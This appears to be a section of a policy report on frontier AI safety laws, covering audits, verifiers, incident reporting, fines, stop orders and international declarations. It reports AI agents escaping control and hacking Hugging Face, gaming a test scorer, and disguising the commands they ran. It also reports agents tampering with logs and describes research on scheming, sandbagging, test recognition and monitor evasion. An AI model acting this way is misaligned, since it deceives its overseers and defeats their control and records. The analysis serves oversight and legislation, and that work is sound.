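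British critics of regulation make the same point about access. Smith cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. These figures are weak evidence against a planning duty because Britain had no frontier AI law. Something else must explain its 7%, and the same causes probably explain much of the EU figure.

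Each country's experience of AI incidents matters too. The Australian government was a victim of an escaped agent, and its proposals deal with misaligned behaviour and late reporting, the two things that went wrong. Britain's most visible scare came in October, when someone used OpenAI's technology to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. 32 government services went offline for a time while engineers dealt with the flaw, but nobody had lost control of an AI system. Ministers had tabled their clause in the cybersecurity bill before the flaw became public, but events like this make it easier to pass a law about hacking than one about whether developers can shut down their own models.

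## Can outsiders check that a plan is adequate and followed?

Of the planning laws passed so far, only Illinois's requires a developer to hire an outsider to check whether it follows its plan. Outsiders could conduct a compliance audit to establish whether the developer did what the law and its own plan require, an adequacy assessment to judge whether the plan and the safeguards reduce the risk enough, or both.

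### Passing one check and failing the other

Suppose a developer's plan covers agents that work on the company's own software. Before the agents go into wide use, staff must stage 200 attacks on the monitoring system, and it must catch at least 80% of them. The monitor catches 170, and a manager signs the approval. A compliance auditor finds the test records and a signature dated before the launch, so the developer passes the audit.

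An adequacy assessor looking at the same records could reasonably call the safeguards inadequate, even though the developer kept every promise. The monitor missed 15% of the test attacks, and the team that built the monitor also wrote those attacks. At that rate, if agents made ten real attempts a year, as in the earlier estimate, the company should expect to miss one or two. The agents can also reach the servers that hold the model's weights, and a single successful copy might be irreversible.

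A developer can also break its plan while its agents remain well contained. For example, it might promise to review their permissions every week and then skip two reviews.

### Illinois's yearly audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the audits and the duty to publish and follow a plan both begin on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors will have little past conduct to examine.

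Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, without redactions. But the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect real secrets, but they make it harder for an auditor to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

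The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Assessing their authority could expose a communication failure like the one at OpenAI before July. The plan must describe a review of whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, so the auditor can also check that the developer did this review, but doesn't have to judge whether it reached the right conclusion.

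The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact what the law permits, so they may never see the passages they would most want to ask about.

### The federal bill's auditors and verifiers

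The FRONTIER Act bill would require both kinds of check. Its compliance audit provision copies much of Illinois's wording but would also give the auditor access to staff and systems, so the auditor could interview engineers or watch a shutdown drill. The audit would be narrower than Illinois's, which covers compliance with the law's whole section on plans. The federal auditor would check only whether the developer followed its own plan, so on a literal reading, a developer could pass even if its plan omitted a required subject.

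For adequacy, the very largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Under Secretary of Commerce would license. The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives these verifiers much more than an auditor gets in Illinois:

- A verifier may see unredacted materials, records, staff and systems on request, including those concerning internal use. It must describe in its report any material limit on its access.
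- It reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer therefore can't negotiate over the wording before officials see it.
- If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the verifier must report this within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

A company that must "retain" a verifier would presumably pay it, though the bill's section on verifiers doesn't specify who pays. The Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and funding.

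These verifiers would apply an unusual standard, which accepts safeguards if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year, and the developer puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Another safeguard that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion in expected losses, but the standard wouldn't require it because the benefits already outweigh the risk. British workplace safety law handles this better by requiring employers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when the work is very valuable.

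The test's result also depends heavily on guesses. If the true chance of disaster is 10%, the expected loss is $100 billion and the same model fails. Two honest verifiers could easily differ by that much over loss of control. The developer and its customers also get most of the benefits, while the harm may fall on other people. The bill would at least make someone outside the company consider whether the risk is worth taking, and the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for how verifiers do so.

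A critical assessment alone wouldn't stop a model. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on the response. The Under Secretary would also receive that opinion. The verifier would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have to do so within 72 hours.

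Obernolte and Trahan's bill gives verifiers conflicting incentives. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice, so it has good reason to give clear warnings. But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would take the job, because no small organisation could insure itself against a $1 billion claim. Immunity for ordinary carelessness still seems too generous, and a cap on damages would also deal with the insurance problem.

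### Europe's external evaluators

The EU Code generally requires outside evaluators, who must be qualified and have adequate access, information and time. Depending on the risk, that access may include a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, which makes it harder for a company to train its model to pass the test.

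A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early for evaluators and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code lets the parties decide on payment. Evaluators' reports reach the AI Office as part of the model report, as far as confidentiality allows.

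Each signatory checks its own compliance once a year. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can investigate further by evaluating a model itself or appointing independent experts to do so. The Commission would choose those experts, a power no American regulator has under the laws described here.

### California's two auditor laws

California has regulated outside verifiers before requiring any outside check. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations. Companies don't have to use one, but those that do may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier reports to the state every year on its own methods, funding and governance, but doesn't have to include its findings about any client.

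*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from Sen. McNerney's office, accurately calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework". According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have created a commission to publish one set of standards for legal compliance and a stricter set for safety well beyond it. The final law has neither the commission nor the two levels. It does give developers a modest reason to volunteer. A court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

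The companion law regulates people who audit compliance with state law. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct such audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not evaluate their own work, and they must keep their evidence for ten years. Their report must describe any important gaps in their access. It goes to the company they audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to send it to the state. But SB 53 requires no audit, so for frontier developers the registry will mainly matter if California later adds an audit requirement.

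| Check | What it covers | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | Compliance with the law and the plan | The developer | All necessary materials, unredacted | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act bill, auditor | Compliance with the plan | The developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | The developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy |
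| FRONTIER Act bill, verifier | Adequacy | Not stated, presumably the developer | The same, including internal use | The developer and the Under Secretary at once; the public gets a redacted copy |
| EU Code, evaluator | The model's abilities and tendencies | Left to the parties | The model and relevant information | The developer, then the AI Office |
| SB 813, verifier | Risk, if a company volunteers | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | Not specified; the state learns about the verifier's methods |
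| AB 1405, auditor | Compliance with state law | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | The company |

### What tests can establish

An assessor who judges adequacy will depend heavily on tests, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied how much this matters. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They ran 26 evaluations, covering more than 180 situations unlike those in training, and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. After the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

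The trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test. They took fewer covert actions when the researchers edited the reasoning text to include that suspicion, and more when the researchers removed it. The researchers could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement. A regulator who saw only the figures above would miss this and conclude that the training had made the models about thirty times safer.

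A low rate of misbehaviour in a test is weak evidence unless the developer also reports how often the model recognised the test. Even then, the developer can count only the cases where the model wrote down that it recognised it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers tried to get around this by suppressing patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became more common. An outsider with only a right to read documents could not repeat this experiment, because it requires deep access to the model.

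Assessors also rely on a model's reasoning text, and OpenAI found in 2026 that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor. A plan that depends on reading this text could be adequate for one model and inadequate for the next. An auditor who checks only whether the developer follows the plan would have no reason to object. This risk is a strong argument for the federal bill's seven-day duty to correct an outdated finding, and against relying on an annual check.

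### What access makes possible

METR's pilot assessment in early 2026 showed how much more outsiders can learn from inside a company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's main conclusion, in its *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. As part of the work, according to Wiblin in *Landmark new METR report*, a red-teamer spent three weeks inside Anthropic, pretending to be a malicious Claude and looking for ways to get away with such a deployment. Someone with that access can find out where a monitor fails, rather than only confirming from documents that it exists.

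For the investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity, including the raw reasoning text, and arranged conversations with staff. METR could establish from the reasoning why agents joined the attack, which it could not have learned from logs of their actions alone. Most often, the agents wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

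The investigators also found that in at least 96 of the transcripts, or more than 7%, an agent had made the record display one command while it ran another. These were crude trials and easy to spot. Agents also altered some logs, though the investigators saw no successful change to the source of the transcripts they had received. Auditors normally treat a company's records as evidence of what happened. With AI agents, they first have to check that the agents can't write to those records, a check that neither Illinois's law nor the federal bill expressly requires.

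The investigation had serious limits, however. The agreement with OpenAI excluded whether the company's safeguards worked, how far the breach went and whether the planned fixes were good enough, so the investigation did not assess compliance or adequacy. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had planned a two-day visit but needed two more visits to fill gaps in the data. They used an AI to read the transcripts, and in one case its write-up did not make clear that an agent had done something plainly malicious. A second AI reviewed that case and suggested that the first might have exaggerated.

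Evaluators already embedded in the company might have done better, because they could have seen the warning signs in May as they appeared and asked why nobody had acted on them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to hosting embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. How useful these evaluators are will depend heavily on whether they are allowed to choose their own questions and report to officials without the company's consent.

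Evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff might also come to think like them. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. Rotating evaluators regularly would help. A legislature could also require evaluators to send their findings directly to the regulator, as the federal bill does for verifiers.

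### Can a paid checker be independent?

Financial auditing shows the risk of relying on private checkers. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and creating a board to inspect their work, but companies still choose and pay their auditors.

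The AI laws apply only part of this lesson. Illinois's law and the federal bill forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. Illinois also doesn't license or inspect its auditors. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could go easy on a company and take a job there soon after the audit ends.

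Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. A pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about loss of control. Still, random assignment and common funding would remove the auditor's reason to please the developer. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its law, so its legislature could use the same mechanism to pay auditors.

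### Too few assessors

Common funding won't help if there are no qualified auditors to hire. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that Illinois's timetable leaves roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The people who understand frontier models best mostly work for frontier developers, which can pay far more than auditing firms can. A mandate could therefore attract firms that produce tidy reports without knowing how to test a model.

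Supporters reply, fairly, that nobody will train as an assessor until a law creates the demand, and that only a few developers will need one. The shortage is much less severe for compliance audits, where an ordinary auditor can do most of the work with help from a few specialists. It is serious for judging whether a plan is adequate, and the federal bill allows for this by letting verifiers subcontract specialised work. Developers' duty to retain a verifier under the bill begins no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary licenses one that can take on a client. This avoids imposing a duty that developers cannot meet, but the duty never starts if no organisation qualifies or an unsympathetic Under Secretary licenses none. Rep. Lori Trahan's office highlights a yearly report to Congress on the market for verifiers, which would at least make such a failure visible.

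### Government testers

Governments could also do the testing themselves. An institute such as Britain's AISI doesn't need a developer's fees, can handle classified information and can compare several companies' models using the same methods. But AISI has no legal right of entry, so it can test only what developers agree to show it. Ministers can also cut a public institute's budget or change its priorities, and it has to recruit from the same small pool of experts. AISI's own incident shows that official testers make mistakes too.

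A legislature could give an institute a right of access, as the EU has given the Commission, but the institute would struggle to keep staff inside every large developer all year. It makes more sense to let private verifiers do the continuous checking and have public experts repeat some of it. The federal bill would allow something close to this, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. The Under Secretary would have to assign that assessment to someone other than the original verifier to catch careless work.

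## What happens when a developer breaks the duty or its plan fails?

Auditors can't punish a developer for the breaches they find, so a planning duty also needs consequences. The mildest is having to tell the authorities what went wrong. A state can also fine the developer, order it to stop using a model, prosecute it or let victims sue. Fines mostly punish developers that break their plans, so the other measures matter more when a developer follows its plan carefully and still loses control of a model.

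### Incident reports

METR's summary of the state laws and the EU Code shows that deadlines for reporting an incident vary a lot. The table also includes the FRONTIER Act bill.

| Law | Deadline |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
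| EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| FRONTIER Act bill | 72 hours |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August 2026 but did not tell the Australian agency until 10 September. If these rules had applied and the breach had counted as an incident, a report would have been due by 15 August under the 72-hour rule, 17 August under the EU Code and 27 August under SB 53. The breach probably did not count as an incident under SB 53. The reports would have gone to regulators, who would still have had to warn the victim.

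The deadline usually runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets longer than a careful one. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the company says it learned that it had lost control in July only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A legislature could instead run the deadline from when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident. That date is harder to prove, but developers would no longer get more time by monitoring poorly.

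A developer rarely knows the cause of an incident after three days, so the EU Code requires further reports at least every four weeks until the developer has resolved the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

Punishing developers for what they disclose can also discourage disclosure. California's complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state had good reason to use this, but other developers' lawyers may now advise their clients to record and disclose less. American aviation regulators reduce this deterrent by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Full immunity seems too generous for a company whose agents have broken into someone else's computers, but a reduced fine for a prompt and complete report would keep some of the incentive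 to report.

### Fines

A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The proposed FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

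Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at over $47 billion a year. Suppose a company of that size could gain $100 million by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model early, and there is a 20% chance that officials find out and impose the maximum fine. Suppose also that under the federal bill the violation lasts 200 days.

| | Maximum fine | Expected fine at a 20% chance | Chance needed to cancel the gain |
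|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $200,000 | Impossible, as the fine is smaller than the gain |
| FRONTIER Act bill, 200 days | $200 million | $40 million | 50% |
| EU, 3% of $47 billion | $1.41 billion | $282 million | About 7% |

SB 53's maximum penalty is about 11 minutes of this company's revenue. Even if it were certain to be caught, the company would gain far more by breaking the duty than it would pay in penalties, unless officials could prove a hundred separate violations. The federal bill's daily fine works better against a continuing breach, because the developer saves money by fixing it quickly. But a developer that skipped one test before one release could argue that the violation lasted only a day.

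Only the European fine deters the company in this example, and the calculation overstates that fine. It uses a run rate, which projects current revenue over a whole year, but the EU uses the previous year's actual turnover, which can be much lower for a company growing this fast. If that turnover was $5 billion, the maximum would be $150 million and the expected fine $30 million, less than a third of the gain. The Commission might also impose far less than the maximum.

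Besides a fine, a developer officially found to have broken its safety plan could lose customers and staff, and the finding might persuade a legislature to pass a stricter law. For a company that has publicly promised to be careful, these other consequences may well be the main deterrent in SB 53. But the deterrent depends on the finding becoming public and on people thinking the broken promise mattered.

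### When the developer writes the promises

SB 53 mainly punishes developers for breaking their own plans, failing to report or publish, and making misleading statements. How precisely a developer words its plan therefore matters a great deal. The first public dispute came five weeks after the law took effect.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that it treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release.

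OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". The company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Based on its tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex did not combine the two. But it said it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relies on substitute tests.

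Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on "long-running tasks". This doesn't prove the allegation, since the card also describes a user steering the model while it works, but it shows how open the term is to dispute.

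The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state has not publicly settled who was right. OpenAI may have always intended its reading, but it explained that reading in the report it published with the model. If a developer can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of release, the plan hardly binds it. Courts often interpret an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and a legislature could tell them to interpret unclear safety plans against the developers that wrote them.

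That wouldn't help with a promise that is clear and requires little, as a second allegation shows. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations in 2026. OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied, and pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which according to the Midas Project doesn't assess loss of control. The company may have assigned the tiers internally, but outsiders can't tell.

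Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million. More importantly, the company is open to this accusation only because it made a specific promise. Unless the law sets minimum content for plans, other developers can avoid the same accusation by promising less.

### Orders to stop

Four American proposals include the power to issue stop orders, which can cost a company far more than SB 53's fines. If a company earns $47 billion a year and half of that comes from one model, suspending the model for 45 days would mean about $2.9 billion in lost sales.

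| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act bill, July text | Imminent catastrophic risk | The Secretary of Commerce | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 for a final one, renewable | Review after the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of the developer's control | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | None reported | Approval before the order |
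| Senate negotiators' draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | The government; details unsettled | None reported | Review after the decision |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain incidents outside structured testing | The Department of Homeland Security | None reported | None reported |

The FRONTIER Act bill is the most detailed. The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, so the power would cover unreleased models. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify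 the order, and then go to federal court in Washington.

Anthropic's draft bill is private, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from an October Politico report, which CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department could then ask a judge to halt the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

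Requiring a judge's approval first protects developers against a politically motivated order. Anthropic has some reason to worry about this, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The requirement would also delay action. American judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but here they would first have to understand disputed technical evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, officials act first and a court reviews the order afterwards, which suits a fast-moving danger better, provided that the review is quick.

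Both bills would also take power away from other agencies. Anthropic's draft would forbid any federal agency except the Commerce Department to suspend a model, and the FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only one for imminent catastrophic risks. If the Commerce Department refused to act, no other agency could step in on those grounds.

The Senate draft is vaguer. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would impose a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September. Cruz described the work as concerning biological and nuclear threats, so loss of control might not count. Republicans also lose their Senate majority in January, so Thune and Cruz will have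 less say over any final text.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their systems, since an order is useless if the developer can't carry it out. The other proposals assume that developers already have this ability. Monique Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says the bill would also cover companies that build frontier models into their own systems, but only those earning at least $500 million a year from the technology. A laboratory that sells nothing would be exempt, even though it might have the least practice at shutting a model down.

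The European Commission can already restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, without having to show that a disaster is imminent. But this power concerns the European market, so it would do little about a model that a company was still training in California.

### Can officials show that a risk is imminent?

The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, according to California's complaint. The FRONTIER Act bill gives a verifier 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary, so the whole attack could have ended before a referral was due. The verifier might not have known there was a risk to refer, since OpenAI's own managers didn't know. If "imminent" means that officials must see a particular disaster coming, they will almost never be able to show that a risk is imminent before the developer has lost control.

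American environmental law offers a more useful meaning of "imminent". Under a federal law on hazardous waste, courts can order action against an "imminent and substantial endangerment". The Supreme Court held in 1996 that the threat must already exist, although the harm may come later. An official applying this test to AI could establish, while people are still in control, that a model has escaped from similar test environments, that the current environment has an unrepaired flaw, and that the last attempt to shut the model down failed.

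The FRONTIER Act bill allows this reading because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Taken literally, however, the definition is too broad. A catastrophic risk only has to be foreseeable and material, so any model that presents one today would qualify, even if a verifier thinks the model's benefits outweigh the danger. A court would probably require more than the literal definition does, but it is unclear how much more.

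Officials would also have to show that the harm could exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no disclosed incident has caused damage on that scale. The Secretary would thus have to use small incidents to argue that a large one is possible, against a company with better data and a lot of money at stake.

Requiring proof of imminent danger is reasonable when officials want to suspend a profitable model for months, but too demanding when they want to pause it for a few days. A legislature could let officials order a short pause after a specific event, such as a failed shutdown or an unexplained connection to the internet, and keep the stricter requirement for longer suspensions. Developers would lose little from a mistaken short pause, particularly if the model was still in testing.

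### Criminal charges and lawsuits by victims

A developer that ignored an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act bill would face a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary fine. The model in the earlier example brings in about $64 million a day, so the fine alone might not persuade the company to stop selling it. The bill therefore also makes wilful violations of an order a crime, which gives executives who might personally face prosecution a much stronger reason to comply.

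The crime would apply only to a company that had defied an earlier order. It would not cover a developer with a bad plan, or managers who misread warning signs as OpenAI's did in July. This seems right for careless rather than deliberate conduct, especially as experts disagree about how to test for loss of control. Australia's suggested offence of failing to prevent harm would go much further, because prosecutors would not need to show that the company had defied an order.

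Victims can't collect damages under SB 53 for a broken plan, since only California's attorney general can seek its fines, so they have to rely on general law. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026 under several general-law theories, including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). The case is about ChatGPT's risks to the public, not escaped agents, but a ruling on how product liability applies to a chatbot could affect later cases about loss of control.

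In a negligence case, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Bhargava told TechTarget that causation is very complicated for AI, because the model, the data and the way a company supervises the system all interact. She said some states won't let a company blame the AI. In a case like the July attack, the records could show in detail what the agents did, but the developer has those records and the victim would need a court order to see them.

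A legal duty to publish a plan helps victims somewhat, because they can use a developer's failure to run a promised test as evidence of carelessness. But it also gives lawyers another reason to keep the promises vague. The Senate's proposed duty of care would avoid this problem if victims could rely on it, because developers could not weaken that duty by writing vague plans.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

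California has acted most forcefully, although not mainly through its AI safety law. In August, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the July attack, and on 29 September the state subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

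The suit claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and engaged in other unfair or unlawful practices. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers a whole community. Both claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53, because SB 53 didn't cover the hacks (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

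General law may be a stronger means of enforcement than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. But California courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after the trial judge counted individual misleading communications about medical implants. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter even more, and SB 53 has no comparable remedy.

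OpenAI says that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims. Bonta will have to show that OpenAI's conduct violated statutes that were not written with AI agents in mind, and he may lose on that point even if the testing was reckless.

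The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It too has to rely on general powers. By early December no developer was publicly known to have paid a fine under SB 53 or under the EU's rules for the most capable models.

The European Commission's August information requests could still lead to fines. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover just for refusing to answer or for giving incomplete or misleading information. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the company had promised to provide information about the incident and its response. If the state and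 OpenAI still disagree about what the company must provide, a judge will have to decide.

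## Do international commitments call for such laws?

No international agreement in force obliges a country to make AI developers plan for loss of control, although governments have discussed the risk at international meetings since 2023. The closest treaty still lacks ratifications. Every penalty for breaking a planning duty comes from state, national or EU law. Legislators have still borrowed from the voluntary texts, most of all from the promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

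### Declarations, codes and dialogues

| Text | Who it applies to | Legally binding? | Control or human oversight | Must states legislate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | No | "Issues of control" as a risk of frontier AI | No |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers that choose to follow it | No | Models that copy themselves or train other models | No |
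| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 20 companies | No | Not named | No |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Models that evade human oversight | No, though ministers recognised a "role to establish frameworks" |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Countries that ratify it, and the EU | Yes, once in force | Oversight of AI in general | Yes, or take other measures |
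| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Nobody | No | The panel can study it | No |
| India summit declaration, 2026 | Countries that endorsed it | No | Not a main subject | No |
| US-China dialogue, 2026 | The two governments | No | A channel for AI incidents | No |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) came out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. China and the United States both endorsed it. The declaration encourages but does not require developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous abilities, in particular to prevent misuse and "issues of control". The countries agreed to build "respective risk-based policies" and accepted that these might differ. In its summary of the discussions, the UK government listed loss of control among the risks that participants found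 particularly pressing.

Six months later, in Seoul, ministers went further. In a statement that appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that a model could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks". None of the other declarations comes as close to calling for a law. But a government could call a set of guidelines a framework, and the sentence covers only "commercially or publicly available" models, not those that developers use only internally. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign the Seoul statement.

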